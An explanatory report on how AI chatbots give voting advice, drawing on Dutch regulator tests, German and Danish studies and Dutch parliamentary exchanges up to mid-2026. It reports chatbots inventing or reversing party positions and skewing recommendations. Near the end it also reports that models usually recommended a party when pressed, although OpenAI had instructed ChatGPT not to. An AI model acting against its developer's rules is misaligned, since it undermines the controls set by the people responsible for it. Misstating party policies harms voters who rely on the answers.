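Zhu starts from a weakness of the questionnaires. A voter who fills in the German Wahl-O-Mat may not understand ten of its 38 statements and may click answers at random, which makes the result precise but partly meaningless. A chatbot can explain the terms when the voter needs them. In research by Zhu and colleagues, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. This does not show that they were better informed, but if chatbots refused to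 discuss politics at all, these voters would probably lose the most.

Voters who ask chatbots about parties can still get factual errors. Zhu was not confident in ChatGPT or other existing products even for this purpose. Michel Schimpf's team tried to solve the problem with Wahl.Chat, the German chatbot that Dormuth and colleagues tested in 2025. Schimpf said it relies on party manifestos, tells users when a party has not addressed a question, and presents statements as a party's claims, not as facts. Users can also check a statement through an internet search.

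These are sensible precautions, but Wahl.Chat did not always behave as Schimpf described, as its wrong guess about the FDP and heating showed. At the 25% error rate that Dormuth and colleagues measured, and if errors were independent, a voter who asked about five positions would get five fully correct answers only about 24% of the time:

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

Outright reversals were rarer, at 5.5%, so the chance that none of the five answers would be reversed is about 75%. Schimpf acknowledged that the tool is still AI and therefore "ultimately probabilistic".

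Naomi Kamoen and Christine Liebrecht of Tilburg University removed that source of error by writing their chatbot's answers themselves. The chatbot explains difficult terms and gives background on the issues, but doesn't tell users which party to choose, according to Univers' *Asking AI which political party to vote for?*. Because it gives only prepared answers, it cannot invent a party position, but it can help only with questions the researchers have foreseen. Writing the answers is manageable for a voting aid with 30 fixed statements, since most of the difficult words are known in advance.

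These proposals are closer to the AP's position than the word "refusal" suggests. The AP wrote that chatbots can make election information more accessible, and it asked companies only to prevent them from giving voting advice. A chatbot could explain what a statement means, quote the relevant passage from a manifesto and refer the voter to StemWijzer, all without recommending a party. This would meet the AP's request and still help the voters Zhu was concerned about.

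It makes sense to draw the line at recommendations, because they are much harder for a voter to check than single claims. A voter can check one claim about one party in its manifesto within minutes, while a recommendation based on 30 statements and 15 parties involves 450 comparisons that the voter doesn't see. Voters could still get around this boundary. For example, a voter could ask which parties want lower rents, then which of those want less immigration, and arrive at a recommendation by elimination.

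### The election result

D66 and the PVV each won 26 of the 150 seats on 29 October, with D66 ahead by fewer than 30,000 votes. The table compares the results of six parties with how often the chatbots had put them first.

| Party | First choices in the AP's test | Seats in 2023 | Seats in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D66 | much less often than the top two | 9 | 26 |
| PVV | about 30% | 37 | 26 |
| VVD | much less often than the top two | 24 | 22 |
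| GroenLinks-PvdA | about 25% | 25 | 20 |
| CDA | almost never | 5 | 18 |
| JA21 | surprisingly often | 1 | 9 |

The seat changes don't show whether chatbots moved votes, because the campaign, the fall of the cabinet and the party leaders affected every voter, including the large majority who never asked a chatbot. The two parties that the chatbots favoured most both lost seats, while the CDA more than tripled its total, but someone who believed that chatbots had moved votes could point to JA21 instead.

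These totals could easily hide an effect, as a rough calculation shows. About 10.5 million people voted, so a seat corresponded to some 70,000 votes. Suppose that 10% of voters asked a chatbot for a recommendation, that it recommended the wrong party to 31% of them, as in the earlier illustration, and that one in five of those followed the advice. About 65,000 votes would have changed, or slightly less than one seat. That is small compared with D66's gain of 17 seats, but more than twice the gap in votes between D66 and the PVV.

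## The 2026 municipal elections, the government's response and later research

Dutch voters elected municipal councils on 18 March 2026. In February, the AP had repeated in the sixth edition of the RAN that chatbots put voters' information at risk at election time. Municipal elections are harder for a chatbot than national ones because each municipality has its own list of parties. In the eleven municipalities that tried out a new ballot paper, the number of parties ranged from 4 to 18, according to a plan attached to *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026), a letter to parliament from interior minister Pieter Heerma. Many are local parties that stand in only one municipality and rarely appear in the national press.

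### Chatbots and local parties

The AP ran another test before this election. Its warning that chatbots ignore local parties made the news on 12 March, six days before the vote, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page. The AP tested five chatbots, the four from October plus Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email. The chatbots tended to recommend national parties such as the VVD, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA instead. In several cases they also credited parties with invented policies, or with the opposite of what their manifestos proposed.

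Beeble's account is second-hand and leaves out most of the test's design, so the 1% is hard to interpret. In the October test, the benchmark was 13.3%, the score a perfect chatbot would get. The benchmark for the municipal test depends on how many of the AP's profiles fitted a local party.

The meaning of this result also depends on whether the AP told the chatbots where the voter lived. If it did, the result is very poor, because local parties would have been the best match for many voters. If it didn't, no adviser could have known which local parties were on the ballot, and the chatbots should have asked. The word "specific" also allows for replies that suggested looking at local parties without naming one.

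Either way, the result fits the idea that chatbots favour parties that appear often in their training data. A party that exists in only one town may have little more than its own website and some regional newspaper coverage. A chatbot that searches the web could find those pages, but only if it has the name of the town.

### Voting aids built on AI

Some people had used language models to build their own voting aids. In February 2026 regional media reported errors in such tools in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. The broadcaster RTV Utrecht reported that one of them recommended parties that were not standing. These reports led Bikker, a member of parliament for the small Christian party ChristenUnie, to put written questions to Heerma, the interior minister (*Vragen van het lid Bikker*, Bikker and Heerma, 2026). Heerma gave keus.nl, a website built on Claude, as an example of an AI voting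 aid, though neither of them identified it as the tool in the RTV Utrecht report. By 13 March the maker of keus.nl had taken the site offline.

The maker of such a website is responsible for its advice and, unlike the maker of a general chatbot, can't argue that matching voters with parties was never the intended purpose. A tool like keus.nl therefore fits the AI Act's high-risk category much more clearly than ChatGPT does. The AP's October request also applies to these tools only indirectly, because a company can make its own chatbot decline to give voting advice while other developers use the underlying model to provide it.

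The errors are also easier to spot, because local politicians can fill in a public voting aid for their own town and see that it gets their party wrong, as parties in Gouda and Leiden evidently did. Complaints may have helped get keus.nl taken down within weeks, without any regulator stepping in. A party cannot check in the same way what ChatGPT tells thousands of people in private conversations.

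A developer can prevent a tool from recommending parties that aren't standing by programming it to choose only from those on the public candidate lists. Wrong policy positions are harder to prevent. Heerma wrote that answers stay unreliable even when the developer gives the model very strict instructions. That is plausible, because instructions can't supply the contents of a local manifesto that the model was never given. Giving it the manifesto should help more, as the results of Peters and colleagues suggest.

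### The minister's answers to parliament

In the questions submitted on 20 February, Bikker asked what the government had done with the AP's October findings. Heerma answered on 13 March, five days before the election, that they had helped prompt talks with companies that offer language models. In the letter of 4 March, Heerma named two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The ministry had also met Google in February, but to discuss the company's duties as a large online platform. Heerma did not mention talks with xAI or Mistral, the other two companies whose chatbots the AP had tested in October.

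Heerma explained that the state had so far neither taken on a role in voting aids, including those made with AI, nor tried to influence them, because it has to stay neutral in the debate around elections. Heerma now saw the reliability, clarity and transparency of voting aids coming under pressure, and was looking into whether the government could and should help protect these qualities. Parliament would learn more from the evaluation of the municipal elections, due before the summer.

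Heerma also confirmed that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that fall short on those three points. The government was still drafting the law that would organise Dutch supervision under the AI Act. In February, the AP had lowered its rating of the rules and powers for supervising AI from "needs attention" to "insufficient progress".

The minister, Heerma, seems to have read the AI Act more narrowly than the AP and not to have regarded general chatbots as high-risk. Heerma noted that systems used to influence how people vote count as high-risk, but added that national law was not yet sufficient to regulate the use of "the other AI chatbots" as voting aids. For general chatbots, the ministry relied on talks with the companies, raising the matter with the European Commission and making voters more aware of the risks.

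Heerma did not answer several of Bikker's questions. Bikker asked who is liable for wrong information and whether the government could force the makers to change or close their tools. Heerma referred to an earlier answer that does not discuss liability. He advised parties that found errors to contact the maker themselves. The Kiesraad, the Dutch electoral council, had asked municipalities in its newsletter to inform residents about the risks.

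In 2024 the government objected to regulating voting aids because it thought a minister should stay neutral and not decide what a party meant by its manifesto. Neutrality is a good reason to avoid that decision, but a much weaker reason to set no standards at all. Checking whether a recommended party is on the ballot takes no political judgment, and neither does requiring a tool to show where it found a party's position. The government could write such rules without taking sides, but it would need a body to enforce them, preferably one at some distance from ministers who belong to the competing parties.

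### The election evaluation of July 2026

The promised evaluation came on 2 July in the *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). Its one paragraph on AI voting advice introduces no new rule or ban. Heerma wrote that the government's role needed to become clearer and announced an inquiry, with help from experts and organisations such as the AP, into how to embed democratic values in AI applications. The inquiry would consider risks as well as opportunities such as wider participation. According to a footnote, this fulfilled the promise to Bikker.

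Little had changed since March, when Heerma was already looking into the government's role. The paragraph sets no date for the results. The same letter goes much further on foreign manipulation of elections, with plans for legislation and a new detection organisation, and a progress report due at the end of the year. The next elections, for the provinces and water boards, are on 17 March 2027.

Heerma also wrote that voters had used AI voting aids more often in the run-up to the elections. The source cited, the AP's press release of October 2025, reported a test of the advice, not a survey of use. The claim may well be true, since the sixth edition of the RAN cites research in which the number of active chatbot users had almost doubled since May 2024. But the government was making policy when nobody had properly measured how many voters used these aids. When Bikker asked how many people had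 used the tools in the news reports, Heerma did not know.

### The Danish study

In February and March 2026, around the Danish general election, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues ran tests similar to the AP's on several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They used statements from Danish candidate tests, voting aids that match voters with individual candidates. The models got no background information and had to rely on their training data.

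The researchers first asked the models for their own positions and placed these on two scales, economic policy and libertarian to authoritarian. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, all the models were in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the chatbots to recommend a party, as the AP had done. They created fictional voters from real candidates' answers. The chatbots chose three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a long-established liberal party, first. The university gives no percentages, so the size of the skew can't be compared with that in the Dutch test.

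The recommendations did not simply follow the models' own opinions. The university's list of parties recommended too often includes neither the Social Democrats nor The Alternative, and Liberal Alliance is well to the right of both. The Danish results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots simply pick well-known parties. Venstre has supplied several prime ministers and must appear in far more Danish texts than the Moderates, a party founded in 2022. The AP's results for JA21 and the CDA were similarly hard to explain.

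Candidates' answers make good test material because members of the same party disagree on some points, as voters do. But candidates are more consistent and better informed than most voters.

### Gemini's advice to German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used data from real voters and reached a milder conclusion. Their sample was 6,022 people who had answered a survey after voting in the 2025 German federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on each of three issues and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches, without saying how anyone had voted, and asked which party each person should vote for.

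They then measured how well a party fits a voter, which they call congruence:

congruence = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + w₃ × |x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is the importance the voter gives it. The party positions come from a survey of political scientists. A perfect fit scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score, especially on issues the voter cares about. The numbers in this example are invented.

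| Issue (1 to 11) | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes, fewer social services | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Restrict immigration | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Growth before climate | 7 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| **Congruence** | | | **−16** | **−19** | **−27** |

For Party A, the calculation is −(3 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) = −16. Party A is the best match, so the researchers' expert model would recommend it. If the voter had chosen Party C and Gemini recommended Party B, the advice would improve the voter's congruence by 8 points, from −27 to −19, but still fall 3 points short of the best available. A chatbot's recommendation can therefore be better than the voter's own choice but worse than a voting aid's.

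Gemini's advice would have pointed just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. It would have pointed about a third to the same party and just over 12% to one further from their views. Gemini named the best party, according to the expert model, for just under 70% of voters and a worse one for 32%.

Gemini recommended some parties too often and others too rarely. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% in the expert model. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% in the expert model, and hardly ever named BSW, which combines left-wing economics with a restrictive line on immigration. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, while most of those matched with Die Linke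 were told to vote SPD. Gemini usually chose the correct side of the political spectrum but the wrong party, which resembles the vacuum-cleaner effect that the AP had described a year earlier.

Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. The AfD may appear more often in the training data. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Or it may recommend parties that take a strong stand on the voter's side of an issue over those whose positions are closest to the voter's. In the example, this rule would favour Party B on immigration, because at 11 it is more firmly on the voter's side than Party A at 8. But the rule should also have pushed left-wing voters towards Die Linke, and Gemini steered them away from it. The amount of training data fits both results better, at least in Germany.

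### Why the German verdict is milder

Much of the contrast with the AP's findings comes from the use of different measures. The reassuring 12% comes from comparing Gemini's advice with the party people had voted for, which for many was not the party closest to them. The AP compared each recommendation with the correct match, so the comparable German figure is 32%. The AP's totals imply that at least 43% of its profiles got the wrong party. Several differences in design could explain the remaining gap.

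| Design | AP, October 2025 | Atkinson and Saproza | Likely effect on the German error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Profiles that each fitted one party | Real voters, so large parties count for more | Lower |
| Views | Close to one party's programme | Often between parties | Higher |
| Issues | Statements from two voting aids | Three, each with a rating of importance | Lower |
| Parties | 15 | 7 | Lower |
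| Model | Four chatbots of autumn 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Probably lower |

How the voters were chosen could explain most of the gap by itself. Weighting the AP's results by party size, using the same rough assumptions as earlier, lowers the error rate to 31%, almost the same as in Germany. The match is partly luck, since the countries and their parties differ, but it makes the German result weak evidence that chatbots have improved.

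Fewer issues and parties also make the task easier. Gemini's task required only a general idea of where seven parties stand on three of the best-known questions in German politics, whereas the AP's chatbots had to distinguish between parties as close as JA21 and the VVD. To find out how much the newer model contributed, researchers would have to give the AP's profiles to old and new versions of the same chatbot.

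Using only three issues also limits what the gains mean. The voters who stood to gain most from Gemini's advice had voted for Die Linke or BSW. The three issues did not include rents or the war in Ukraine, which were very important in those parties' campaigns. Some of these voters may have had good reasons for a choice that the formula counts as a poor match. Atkinson and Saproza accept that voters have many other reasons for their choices, and treat the measure as a first test.

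The study also tested whether a chatbot gives the same advice twice, which the AP's press release had left open. In a second run of the whole test, the totals for each party were practically identical, so the skew persisted, but only 85% of voters got the same party as before. StemWijzer uses a fixed scoring rule, so the same answers always produce the same advice.

Refusals would probably not have protected these voters. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly", but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. Their prompt for Gemini also asked for only a party name, which left no room for a warning or a referral to a voting aid.

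The study does give companies a reason to hesitate before blocking voting advice altogether. The predicted gain in congruence was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Conventional voting aids mostly reach people who are interested in politics. If a chatbot refuses to give advice, these people can use StemWijzer instead, but someone who would never open a voting aid may end up with no advice at all.
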